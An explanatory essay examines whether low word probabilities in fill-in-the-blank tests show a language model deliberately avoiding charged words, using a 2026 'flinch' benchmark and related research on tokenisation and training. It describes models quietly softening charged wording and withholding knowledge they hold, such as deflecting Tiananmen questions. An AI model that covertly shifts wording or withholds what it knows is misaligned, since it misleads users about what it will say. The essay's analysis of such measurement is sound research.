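# Does the probability of a word in a fill-in-the-blank sentence show a language model's preference?

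## What a model computes when it fills a blank

Most readers would fill the blank in "The family faces immediate ___ without any legal recourse" with "deportation" or "eviction". Nobody would choose "financial", because the sentence would be ungrammatical. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes a probability for every candidate word. Some researchers and commentators treat these probabilities as evidence about the model itself. If "deportation" gets a lower probability than seems warranted, they conclude that the model steers away from the word. The example sentence comes from an April 2026 test that relied on this reasoning. Whether the reasoning works depends first on what the probability measures.

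### From scores to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of less common ones. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of possible tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given some text, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token's next-token probability is the probability the model gives to that token coming next after the text.

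Here is the calculation for "The family faces immediate", with invented scores and a four-token vocabulary. The last column repeats the calculation with "financial" removed.

| Token | Score | e to that power | Probability | Probability without "financial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | – |
| eviction | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.665 |
| deportation | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.245 |
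| danger | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.090 |

"Deportation" has a score of 1 in both columns, but its probability nearly triples when the strongest competitor is removed. A word's probability is its share of a fixed total, so it also depends on the other words' scores. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their own scores, so "eviction" is 2.7 times as probable as "deportation" in both columns.

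Softmax also never returns exactly zero. As Pimentel and Meister (2024) note in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, most neural language models therefore give some probability to every sequence of tokens, however absurd. Anyone who calls a probability low needs to state what they are comparing it with.

To produce text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

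### Scoring a word that has several tokens

Computing the probability of even one word requires the chain rule if the tokeniser splits it. Suppose it splits "deportation" into "deport" and "ation". To use invented numbers, the model might give "deport" a probability of 0.05 after "The family faces immediate", and then give "ation" a probability of 0.90 once "deport" is in place. The probability of the whole word is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, because out of every thousand continuations, fifty begin with "deport" and forty-five of those go on to "ation". Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

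The bare verb "deport" is ungrammatical in this gap, but its token has a probability of 0.05, so the plain calculation scores it above "deportation". The longer word can never score higher, because its score is the shorter word's score multiplied by a number no greater than 1. Oh and Schuler (2024) describe this problem in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. They compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 XL, the model they used, splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so "matron" can never outscore "mat", although it is plainly the better word. They also prove that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one, because the calculation counts the same probability towards both the short word and the longer words that begin with it.

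This happens because most current vocabularies attach the space to the front of the following token, so the token "deport" doesn't show whether the word has ended. Pimentel and Meister and, independently, Oh and Schuler proposed the same correction. They multiply the plain product by the total probability the model gives, right after the target word, to tokens that begin a new word or end the text. They then divide by the same total measured just before the target word. In the invented example, suppose the total is 1 before the gap, 0.02 after "deport" and 0.98 after "deportation". The score of "deport" then falls from 0.05 to 0.001, while that of "deportation" falls only from 0.045 to 0.044, which puts the two words in the right order.

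The effect of the correction varies from word to word. Pimentel and Meister used the corrected formula to rerun two earlier lines of research, on reading times and on word lengths. The measurements changed by statistically significant amounts, but the earlier conclusions held. Oh and Schuler expect the largest changes next to spaces to which the model assigns a low probability, for instance at the end of a clause, where a comma is more likely. The correction will often be small for a noun like "eviction", but for a word that also begins longer words, it can determine which of the compared words gets the higher probability.

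Capitals and spaces also affect which tokens represent a word. Land and Meister (2026) report in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that one English word can occupy up to six separate vocabulary entries: lower case, initial capital or all capitals, each with and without a leading space. The model learns each entry from its own occurrences. In a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022, they count 5,178 words for which adding or removing a leading space changes the word from one token to two or more. "Together" is a single token after a space, but without the space it becomes "to" plus "gether". If a tester leaves a space at the end of the prompt and then scores "deportation" without a leading space, they may be measuring different tokens from those in ordinary text. Writing the sentence in capitals may also change how the word is split.

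The number of pieces a word is split into also affects its probability, even when the letters are the same. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. Common tokenisers build their vocabularies from a ranked list with an arbitrary cut-off, so the researchers compared strings that had just made the list with strings that had just missed it. Comparing long words with short ones would not have isolated the effect, because tokenisers keep frequent words whole and the two groups therefore differ in frequency. Being a single token raised a string's probability by up to 17 times in small models, and by about 2.7 times in models with 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also proved that a model which matched its training text perfectly would show no such effect.

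The gap was smaller in the larger models, and today's leading models are far larger than any in that experiment, so the factor of 2.7 is not a reliable estimate for them. The direction of the gap is still a problem for tests of charged vocabulary. If "eviction" is one token and "deportation" is two, part of the difference in their probabilities may come from the tokeniser.

The same letters can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, "de", "port" and "ation" also spell "deportation". Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible splits, and *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) notes that computing this sum exactly is intractable in general. Testers normally score only the split that the tokeniser produces, which is the one the model was trained on.

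### The half of the sentence that plays no part

Some earlier models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, fill a blank using the text on both sides of it. BERT's developers trained it as a masked model, hiding words in the middle of sentences and having it predict them. In the example sentence, BERT uses "without any legal recourse" to predict the missing word.

Most of today's generative models, including those behind the well-known chatbots, compute each probability only from the text before the blank. Here, that text is "The family faces immediate". "Financial" is a good next word, since the sentence may go on to "hardship" or "ruin". The text after the blank makes "financial" impossible for a human reader, but it can affect a generative model's probabilities only if the tester supplies it in some other way.

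One such method is to show the model the entire sentence and ask which word is missing. This changes the task as well as the input. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that the result should not be treated as equivalent to a masked model's probability, because a masked model estimates how often each word occurs in that position, while an instruction to supply the missing word calls for a single best answer.

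### What training does to the numbers

Their distinction rests on how developers make these models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The result is a base model. If pretraining worked perfectly, the probability of "deportation" after "The family faces immediate" would equal the fraction of times that word follows the phrase in text like the training data.

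Such a share describes what people write, which can differ from how the world is. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work which found that language models tend to call bananas green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of yellow bananas.

The second stage, instruction tuning, applies the same arithmetic to requests paired with helpful replies and produces an instruction-tuned model. The replies are a selected sample of language, so the model moves towards word frequencies that may differ from those in its pretraining text.

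Most developers then add preference tuning. A second model, trained on human judgements, scores each reply, and the tuning makes high-scoring replies more probable. Without a restraint, the optimal model would put all its probability on the top-scoring reply, so developers penalize drifting too far from the earlier model. The score applies to the whole reply, but tuning can make a reply less probable only by lowering the probability of tokens within it. If raters tend to mark down blunt wording, blunt words can become less probable even though nobody made a list of them.

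Wagner and Abend illustrate the change with a coin that lands on heads more often than tails. If heads comes up 60 per cent of the time (an invented figure), a model that faithfully continues reports of such tosses should write "heads" about 60 per cent of the time. A model that has to predict an unseen toss, and is rewarded only for being right, should answer "heads" every time. Similarly, if "eviction" is slightly more common in the blank than "deportation", a model that gives the single best answer would give nearly all the probability to "eviction". The probability of "deportation" would drop almost to zero, even though nothing in training had counted against it.

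Wagner and Abend make the same point about the phrasing of prompts. If a model is given only the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows that fragment in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most frequent continuation, its probability should be close to 1. These are the ideal results for each kind of training and prompt, and Wagner and Abend did not measure how close real models come to them. A chatbot's model that receives a sentence fragment with no request may well give a probability somewhere in between.

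### Why a word can score low

Even if a tester has avoided tokenisation problems, a low probability for "deportation" has at least five possible explanations, and the tester can't tell from the probability alone which of them apply.

The word may lack fluency, which is how well a word fits its sentence in grammar, sense and common usage. "Deport" is ungrammatical in the blank, and "deportation" would not make sense if the previous sentence had said that the landlord won his case. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) found across several datasets and openly available models that words tend to be less probable in a sentence that contradicts the one it is paired with.

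A word can also make good sense in the blank but have a low probability because writers rarely use it there. The low probability then accurately reflects corpus statistics, meaning how often words and word sequences occur in text. This overlaps with fluency, since "common usage" depends partly on frequency, and no sharp line separates the two. The effect of a better-fitting word is easier to distinguish. In the table above, "financial" received almost two thirds of the total probability, which left less for every other word, common or rare.

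Absence is a low probability that arises because a particular model's training text rarely included the word or the contexts in which it belongs. The developers may have filtered out violent or sexual material, for example, or used few news reports about immigration. People may write the word often, but this model had little chance to learn where it goes.

Avoidance is a learned tendency not to use a word that the model could otherwise produce, because of the word's meaning or how readers react to it. Of the five explanations, only avoidance supports the claim that the model steers away from "deportation". Several of the five can apply at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

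### Inclination, preference and deliberate avoidance

People discussing these tests often confuse inclination with preference. A model's inclination towards a word is how often it would produce that word when writing freely in a given setting. A preference is a stable tendency to choose one wording over another that isn't explained by how often each wording appears in text.

Suppose two models learn from reports on housing disputes that use "eviction" nine times for every "removal", and each then writes many such reports. The first model uses the words in the same nine-to-one proportion. It has a strong inclination towards "eviction" but no preference, because the text it learned from accounts for the whole pattern. The second model writes "eviction" six times out of ten and "removal" four times. It is also inclined towards "eviction", but it uses "removal" four times as often as the text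 it learned from would predict. If this recurs across different sentences and topics, the second model has a preference for "removal". Someone who looked only at which word it used more would wrongly conclude that it prefers "eviction".

This sort of preference may not be avoidance. The second model might have learned "removal" from a batch of legal documents used in its tuning, regardless of how harsh "eviction" sounds. Deliberate avoidance is a stronger claim. It doesn't require a conscious intention, but it does require that the word's low probability depend on the situation and on the word's charge, meaning its power to offend, accuse or alarm, and that the word's rarity not explain the low probability.

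If a model were deliberately avoiding "deportation", it would therefore give the word less probability than usual in a statement that blames a named government, but the usual probability in a dictionary of legal terms. The gap would be larger than the difference in how often people write the word in those two settings. An equally rare but neutral word, such as "arbitration", would show no comparable drop between settings where it fits equally well. If both words became less probable, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as their rarity or how the tokeniser splits them.

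## The case that a low probability shows avoidance

In April 2026, the website Morgin.ai published a test meant to detect avoidance from probabilities alone. The article, *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*, defines the "flinch" as how much less probability a model gives a word than the word "deserves on pure fluency grounds". This baseline is the probability the word would have if only fluency affected it.

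This is a single self-published test, so its scores should carry limited weight. But the reasoning behind it is about the best argument available for reading a low probability as avoidance.

### The fine-tuning that failed

The test grew out of a plan to make money on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, including whether a public figure will say a particular word. Anyone who could simulate the speaker well would have an edge. According to llmmadness in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, the team wanted to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary. They took an "uncensored" model, one altered so that it no longer declines requests, and fine-tuned it on her briefings. They planned to simulate future briefings and bet on the words that came up.

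In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, the same author writes that no amount of fine-tuning made the model say what Leavitt had said on camera, and that it "kept softening the charged word".

A word that Leavitt uses constantly can stay improbable after fine-tuning if its probability starts low enough. Fine-tuning raises the probability of words in the new text for as long as the model underestimates them, but a word that starts very low has further to rise. Suppose a round of fine-tuning multiplies a word's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by eight. A word that starts at a probability of 0.05 ends at about 0.30, and the model will now use it often, while one that starts at 0.0001 ends at about 0.0008, and a reader of the simulated briefings would probably never see it. These figures are invented, and real training doesn't multiply every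 word's odds by the same factor.

The team used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A heavier method, or more transcripts, might have closed the gap. So the story is some evidence that the charged words started with low probabilities, but much weaker evidence that their meaning was the reason. The test was an attempt to measure those starting probabilities directly.

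### How the test works

The first step was to choose the charged words. They fall into six categories, including criticism of China, of America and of Europe, slurs, and sexual terms. The choice matters because a category's score describes only the words in it. One commenter in the frontpage thread pointed out that the list of slurs leaves out the most notorious racial slur in American English. Another asked why there was no category for criticism of Israel.

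Next, each word needs carrier sentences, which contain the blank where the tester measures the word. The test uses about four per word and 4,442 in all. Secondary accounts disagree about the number of words. Exactly four sentences each would imply about 1,110 words, while the other reported figure, 1,177, would mean an average of about 3.8 sentences per word. The argument doesn't depend on which count is correct, but anyone repeating the test would need to know.

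A good carrier sentence makes the target word, the word under test, the obvious choice for the blank. According to a one-line description on GitHub, apparently of the benchmark's own code, the benchmark measures how much a model shrinks a charged word's probability "when it is the obvious next token in a sentence". For a generative model, the text before the blank must be enough to make the word obvious. "The family faces immediate" is a poor carrier because dozens of nouns and several adjectives could follow. An invented alternative such as "After he lost his asylum appeal, officers took him to the airport for" would be far better. Using several sentences for each word reduces the effect of one badly chosen carrier on the result.

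The third step is to read the probability of the charged word at the blank and compare it with a baseline. No model or corpus supplies the probability that a word "deserves", so in practice the baseline has to come from another model. The article makes this kind of comparison in a passage that llmmadness quotes, where a "safety-filtered pretrain" gives a charged word only "a fraction of the probability an open-data pretrain puts there". A pretrain is a base model, and an open-data pretrain is one whose training text anyone can inspect.

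This second definition of the flinch compares a model with another model, while the first compares it with an ideal. The two definitions agree only if the open model's probabilities match those expected from fluency. The second has the great advantage that a tester can compute it.

Pythia-12b, the model with the least flinch, marks the low end of the scale. The research group EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text that the group had published openly. The choice is sensible in one respect, which is that outsiders can check the training data. If someone suspects that Pythia gives "deportation" a high probability merely because the Pile is full of immigration news, they can count how much there is. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models.

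Finally, the test turns the shortfalls into scores from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a larger flinch. These scores depend on whether the tester measures shortfalls as differences or ratios. Suppose the open model gives one word a probability of 0.04 and another 0.0004, and the tested model gives them 0.002 and 0.00002. The differences are 0.038 and 0.00038, which makes the second shortfall look trivial, but both probabilities have fallen by a factor of 20. The article's phrase "a fraction of the probability" suggests that the test uses ratios, which are also the better choice for words that are rare to begin with.

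Averaging results into a score for a whole category also hides the evidence that bears most on avoidance, which is in the individual sentences. Take a word whose probability is normal in three carrier sentences and 81 times too low in the fourth. If the tester averages logarithms, its average shortfall is the same as that of a word whose probability is three times too low in all four. A sharp drop only in the sentence where the word would offend or accuse fits deliberate avoidance, while a smaller drop in every sentence looks more like the result of the word being rare in the model's training data.

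### What the test found

The article reports measurements on "seven pretrains from five labs", as quoted by llmmadness. The Japanese news site Gigazine names six models and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9b with its refusals removed, so that altered model may be the seventh "pretrain". The comparison also included Google's Gemma models.

Pythia-12b had the lowest flinch scores. One commenter in the frontpage thread read the article's six-sided chart as showing the most flinching on sexual terms. Another was surprised that the Gemma models had higher scores for criticism of Europe than for criticism of China or America. A third had expected the scores for criticism of China to be "off the charts" but saw mostly "the usual political correctness".

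That expectation was reasonable because open models from Chinese developers, including Qwen, often refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the knowledge and training has taught them to withhold it. If the flinch were a milder form of this behavior, a Chinese model would be expected to show it on criticism of China. It didn't stand out there as expected, which is weak evidence against treating the scores as a measure of what each developer wants to suppress. It is weaker evidence against avoidance in general, because a model can pick up a habit that no developer intended.

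The Gemma result is also hard to interpret. The commenter who noticed it gave two examples of the subjects involved, "Leopold", the Belgian king whose regime brutalised the Congo, and "Amritsar", the Indian city where British troops fired on a crowd in 1919. They guessed that developers had taught the models to tolerate criticism of China and America and had never thought about Europe. That may be right, but "Amritsar" is also much rarer than most words in an American political argument, and a model could give it a low probability for that reason alone.

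The most important result for the avoidance reading is that removing refusals from Qwen3.5-9b did not appear to restore the probability of charged words. The version without refusals showed a slightly larger flinch than the original, but a small difference between two models on one test may be noise, so it is weak evidence that removing refusals makes the flinch worse.

### The argument in steps

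The reasoning from these measurements to avoidance runs as follows.

1. The charged word is the obvious next word in its sentence, so fluency alone would give it a high probability.
2. A model trained on openly published text gives it a higher probability than the tested model does.
3. The tested model's probability falls well below what the word's fluency warrants.
4. Nothing but avoidance explains the shortfall.

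Therefore the tested model avoids the word.

People often go from the first three premises to the conclusion without stating premise 4. The argument is invalid without that premise, because a shortfall in probability can have causes other than avoidance. Adding it makes the argument an inference to the best explanation, whose strength depends on how many rival explanations the test's design rules out.

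The comparison with Pythia tests both models on the same word in the same sentence. If "deportation" were ungrammatical or made no sense in the blank, or if English speakers seldom wrote it after those words, its probability should be low in both models. A large gap must therefore reflect some difference between the models, and a learned tendency to withhold charged words is one possible difference. This makes the comparison much better evidence of avoidance than a low probability in one model, which would show almost nothing on its own.

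The failed fine-tuning adds to the case. One participant in the frontpage thread took the article to mean that the team had fine-tuned both Pythia and Qwen on Leavitt's words from the briefings, after which the most probable word for the blank was "deportation" in Pythia and "financial" in Qwen. If that reading is correct, the briefings can't explain the difference because both models were tuned on them. It must come from what each model had learned before, or from how readily the tuning changed each one.

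Another participant objected to the whole idea because "word guessers don't want anything". That is an objection to the article's title, and it does little to weaken the argument, since training can produce avoidance in a system that wants nothing.

### What avoidance explains well

The avoidance reading is most useful for explaining how a model can answer every request and still soften what it writes, which otherwise looks puzzling. People who test for censorship usually count refusals, so a model that writes a mild speech when asked for a harsh one passes their tests. The article describes this effect as "the probability just moves," a phrase that commenters picked out.

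A model's first few tokens usually determine whether it refuses. The choice between "deportation" and a milder word comes much later, in the middle of a sentence, after the model has started to comply. Training or later editing can change either one without the other. The Qwen result is what one would expect if the two are largely separate. One participant in the frontpage thread had thought that being "uncensored" might be a selling point for models that people run on their own computers, and was surprised by how little removing refusals seemed to achieve.

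Still, a model softens its language only if probability moves from harsh words to milder ones with roughly the same meaning. A shift from "deportation" to "removal" would be softening, but a shift from "deportation" to "financial" would change what the sentence is about. A commenter complained that the article gave no specific word swaps beyond its first example. A list of the words that gained probability in each of the 4,442 contexts would do more to support the avoidance reading than more precise scores would.

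### Where the argument can fail

Each premise has its opponents, and they don't all want the same thing.

Premise 1 fails if the charged word isn't the obvious one. One commenter gave the example sentence to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which chose "eviction" and added that "deportation" could also work "depending on context". This single answer to a fill-in-the-blank request doesn't reveal the probabilities a generative model would give after "The family faces immediate", but it does show that a fluent reader of the full sentence could choose a word other than "deportation". Those who think the probability merely reflects text statistics go further and doubt that fluency can be separated from how often people write the word. A related worry is that a tester who picks the word and builds a sentence to fit it has already decided which word the model should produce.

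Premise 2 can be true without supporting premise 3. Pythia may assign a word more probability than Qwen does because Pythia assigns it too much. The dispute over the baseline concerns this step in the argument. There are also no neutral control words, so a shortfall on charged words could be a shortfall on words of every kind. The tokenisers may differ too. If a slur is one token for Pythia and three for Gemma, some of the gap may come from the splitting, which Lesci and colleagues found can change a string's probability considerably.

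Premise 4 is the weakest. The article calls the flinching models "safety-filtered", and a model whose developers filtered its training text may never have learned where the charged words go. If these are true base models, as the word "pretrain" suggests, no rater has marked down their blunt replies, so preference tuning can't have lowered the word's probability. The remaining explanation is the choice of training text. Text full of cautious rewordings could teach a model to avoid the word, but filtering could just as easily keep the model from learning where the word goes.

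Someone who treats the probability as the model's inclination can accept the measurements and still drop premise 4. On that view, calling a low probability "avoidance" adds a causal explanation that isn't part of the measurement.

The article closes by calling a distribution that reliably deflates some words "a lever", the mechanism someone would build to shape what a billion users read without their noticing. A commenter rightly called this "a pretty large accusation". Even if all four premises hold, they only cover words that a tester placed in sentences that a tester wrote. The claim also requires that the same shortfall appear when the models write their own sentences, and that someone intended it.

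## The case that the probability shows only text statistics

Pythia and the flinching models learned from different text, and a sceptic may think this difference fully explains the flinch, without any suppression of particular words. Pretraining pushes every base model towards the word frequencies of its own training text, so two base models should often give "deportation" different probabilities in the same sentence. If Qwen gives the word a lower probability, the people who wrote Qwen's training text probably used it less in sentences of that kind.

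### Why training copies the corpus

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p over the training text, and researchers call this average the cross-entropy. Take a phrase that occurs many times in the text. Let f be the share of those occurrences in which a certain word comes next, and let q be the model's probability for that word. Averaged over all the occurrences, the loss is the sum of −f log q over every word in the vocabulary. That sum splits into two parts:

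sum of −f log q = sum of −f log f + sum of f log(f/q)

The sum of −f log f doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it. The sum of f log(f/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Since log x is never greater than x − 1, the sum of f log(q/f) is at most the sum of q − f, which is zero because the f's and the q's each add up to one. Inverting the fraction reverses the sign, so the KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when q equals f for every word, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the text's frequencies exactly.

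Suppose writers follow some phrase with "eviction" nine times in ten and with "removal" once in ten. The average loss depends on the model's probabilities as follows.

| Probability of "eviction" | Probability of "removal" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.362 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

A model that gives "removal" only a tenth of its true share has a loss of 0.470, well above the minimum of 0.325. Further training would correct this underestimate, because each time a word appears in the text, training raises its probability in that context. This is a serious problem for the view that a base model avoids words its training text uses freely.

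The argument holds even if the text isn't candid. If newspapers write "removal" where a blunter writer would put "deportation", a model trained on them will also give "removal" the higher probability. The newspapers, not the model, avoided the blunter word, and the model's probability accurately reflects how they wrote.

This account also fits the result for the altered Qwen3.5-9b. Removing the model's refusals didn't get rid of the flinch, as we would expect if the flinch comes from the training text.

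The failed fine-tuning on Karoline Leavitt's briefings is harder for the sceptic to explain. Fine-tuning normally minimises the same cross-entropy on new text, so it should have pushed the model towards her word frequencies. The sceptic has to add that the training was too short or too light, which is plausible. But the derivation describes only the minimum of the loss, and real training runs can end some distance from it.

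The derivation also has a gap that matters for any test with invented sentences. It covers only phrases that occur many times, and most sentences of any length occur once or never. If no one has written the words "After he lost his asylum appeal, officers took him to the airport for" before, nobody can count how often "deportation" follows them, and the model has to extrapolate from similar sentences. "Text statistics" must therefore mean an estimate of what people would write, not a stored count, and that estimate can be wrong.

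### Text, events and answers

Even a perfect estimate of what people would write is easy to mistake for something else. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin to distinguish continuing a text from answering a question. The same example also distinguishes both from estimating how often something happens in the world.

Suppose again that the coin lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, but that people like to write about heads, so 75 per cent of written reports of its tosses say "heads". After "The coin landed on", a model that estimates the distribution of text should give "heads" a probability of 0.75, while one that estimates the distribution of events should give it 0.60. A model rewarded only for guessing right should, as before, give it 1. Each is correct for its task, so a tester who doesn't know which task the model is performing can't say whether 0.75 is too high.

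The text and event figures agree only if the training text consists of faithful reports that cover every outcome in proportion, and people seldom write like that. Wagner and Abend also give the example of a model asked about the shape of the Earth. If about a tenth of the population says that the Earth is flat, a model that samples from the population's answers will confidently say so in about a tenth of its conversations. That figure would reflect how many people say the Earth is flat rather than how likely it is given the evidence.

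Wagner and Abend develop this into a warning in *Express Your Doubts*, a 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that researchers shouldn't read token probabilities as probabilities of events, and should ask the model to state a probability in its reply. In the abstract ICML lists, they call this "the only theoretically sound method", but in the May 2026 preprint they say only that it is theoretically sound. The milder wording seems better. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right, but cite work that found them better than token probabilities.

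The warning concerns the use of token probabilities to forecast events or measure confidence. Morgin.ai did neither, so the warning doesn't refute its test. But it does mean that a low probability for "deportation" doesn't show that the model treats deportation as unlikely for the family.

Wagner and Abend's point about synonyms bears more directly on the test. A text can express the same outcome in several ways, and each wording takes some of the probability. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.12 to the idea that the state will expel the family, split between 0.04 for "deportation", 0.05 for "removal" and 0.03 for "expulsion". A tester who looks only at "deportation" will underestimate the probability of the idea by a factor of three. Adding the probabilities of all the wordings would solve the problem in a case this simple, but Wagner and Abend point out that it quickly gets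 difficult, since it isn't clear how much a reply like "probably heads" should count towards "heads".

### Coins, bananas and negations

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several small open models 50 differently worded prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They calculated the probability of "heads" as a share of the combined probability of "heads" and "tails". Every model they tested favoured heads.

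The researchers then told the models how often the coin landed on heads, in sentences that stated a percentage. The base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent almost regardless of the stated percentage. Wagner and Abend's summary, that the models were biased towards heads even when the prompt said the coin was fair, covers only part of this result. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed on heads, the two cases in which putting all the probability on one answer matches the stated frequency. Within the Pythia family, models with 12 billion parameters fitted the stated percentages no better overall than models with 70 million.

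Example tosses worked much better than a description. When the prompt listed a few earlier results, the probabilities moved towards the frequencies in the list. Three tosses markedly improved Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities, although a hundred didn't remove the error completely. A system that continues patterns in text should behave roughly this way.

It is a mistake to assume that a sensible baseline for the world is also the right baseline for text, as a coin toss shows. A fair coin has a 0.50 chance of landing tails, but a typical base model might give the word "tails" a probability of 0.30, which is lower by a factor of about 1.7. Treating that shortfall as a flinch would mean concluding that the model avoids "tails", which is absurd because nobody has a motive to suppress the word.

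It is less certain that the lean toward "heads" comes from the word's frequency in the training text. Gupta and colleagues infer this partly from the fact that some tokenisers split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests the word was less common in the text used to build their vocabularies. But Lesci and colleagues found that a string gets a higher probability when it is a single token, so some of the lean may come from the split. Counting how often each word follows similar phrases in an open corpus would give better evidence.

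It is also hard to explain as faithful copying why the base models do not follow the stated percentage. Someone who writes that a coin lands on heads 10 per cent of the time is unlikely to then report heads in most tosses. A model that still gives "heads" a probability of 70 per cent has probably failed to learn how such texts continue. "Only text statistics" therefore explains the general lean towards heads better than it explains why the lean persists when the text contradicts it.

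The finding about green bananas, which Wagner and Abend attribute to Paik and colleagues (2021), is an example of reporting bias, in which the most ordinary facts can be rare in text because everyone knows them. A charged word might be rare for the same reason. In a news story about an immigration raid, the reporter may write "the family faces an uncertain future" and not use the word "deportation" in that sentence, because readers already know what the threat is.

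Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that language models of the time often filled a blank after a negation as if the negation weren't there, for example with "fly" after "Birds cannot". "Birds" and "fly" occur together so often that the association outweighed the negation. The colour and negation results both come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they aren't evidence about how today's leading systems handle bananas or negations. They still illustrate how a word can get a high probability because it often appears with other words in the sentence, even when the sentence calls for something else.

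### What is said and how it is said

If a probability reflects what people write, it reflects both what they choose to say and how well they put it into words. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this for whole sentences, in which a sentence's probability depends on the probability of its message and on whether the writer expressed that message grammatically.

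In a simplified model, a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. If writers rarely make mistakes, the probability of a grammatical sentence is close to the probability that someone wants to convey its message. The probability of a version with one mistake is that message probability multiplied by the chance of the mistake. Suppose one message has a probability of one in a million, another has a probability of one in ten billion, and a given mistake happens once in a thousand sentences. The common message with the mistake then has a probability of one in a billion, which is ten times the probability of the rare message in perfect grammar.

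Hu and colleagues found a case like this in which GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People rarely write about several moons emerging, so the message of the grammatical sentence is improbable.

They derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, using two base models for each language. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence, and in a good pair the two convey nearly the same message.

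- Across pairs, the probabilities of the two sentences should rise and fall together, because both contain the probability of the shared message. The models showed a strong correlation, which generally weakened in pairs whose meanings differed more.
- Within a pair, the gap in log probability should track the gap in how acceptable native speakers find the two sentences, because the message cancels out. This held in both languages. The correlation should also weaken as the meanings diverge, and it did so in English but not clearly in Chinese.
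- When someone mixes unrelated sentences together, probability should separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical ones poorly. Even the best of five scoring methods ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. In matched pairs, the models favoured the grammatical sentence about 80 per cent of the time.

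Nearly all of the 280,000 pairs are evidence about the correlation between the paired sentences. Only about 2,100 have human ratings, so there is much less evidence that probability gaps track human judgement. Just over 200 of the rated pairs are Chinese. The missing pattern in Chinese could reflect this small sample or the researchers' method of measuring similarity of meaning.

The account concerns grammar, but the problem is worse for a test of word choice. Replacing "eviction" with "deportation" keeps the sentence grammatical but makes it about a different event. The gap between their probabilities therefore partly reflects how often people have occasion to write about each event. To isolate word choice, a tester has to compare words that mean almost the same thing, such as "deportation" and "removal" in a sentence about an immigration case. Even those differ a little, and Hu and colleagues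 acknowledge that any two sentences with different words convey at least slightly different messages.

Their results also show that probabilities can be evidence of what a model has learned, which counts against dismissing them as "just statistics". The models' probabilities come from text, but comparing them while holding the message nearly constant shows that the models have learned grammar. A sufficiently careful comparison might also show a learned habit of avoidance, though the sceptic is right that a single low probability doesn't.

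### Where the copy goes wrong

All of this assumes that training gets models reasonably close to the distribution behind their text. Nobody can check this directly for English, because nobody knows the true probability of every English sentence. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, avoided the problem by inventing a language whose probabilities they could set.

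The sentences of this language are the numbers from zero to two million written out in English words, such as "one hundred and nine". The researchers assigned each number a probability according to a chosen rule, drew training examples, and trained a small model with about 6.3 million parameters from scratch. They usually drew only a tenth as many examples as there are numbers, so the model had to extrapolate to numbers it had never seen. They then compared the model's probabilities with the true ones using KL divergence, which pretraining reduces in the derivation above.

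| Rule for the probabilities | Divergence at the start | Divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Larger numbers steadily more likely | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| A wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| A wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The model learned the wave that repeats every ten numbers because the last word of a number shows its position in the wave. For example, "one hundred and twelve" and "one hundred and thirty two" end in "twelve" and "two", which both mean that the last digit is 2. No such clue shows whether a number is divisible by 3, so a reader has to work it out, for instance by adding up the digits. The model didn't learn to do this, and it gave neighbouring numbers roughly equal probabilities when their true probabilities differed greatly.

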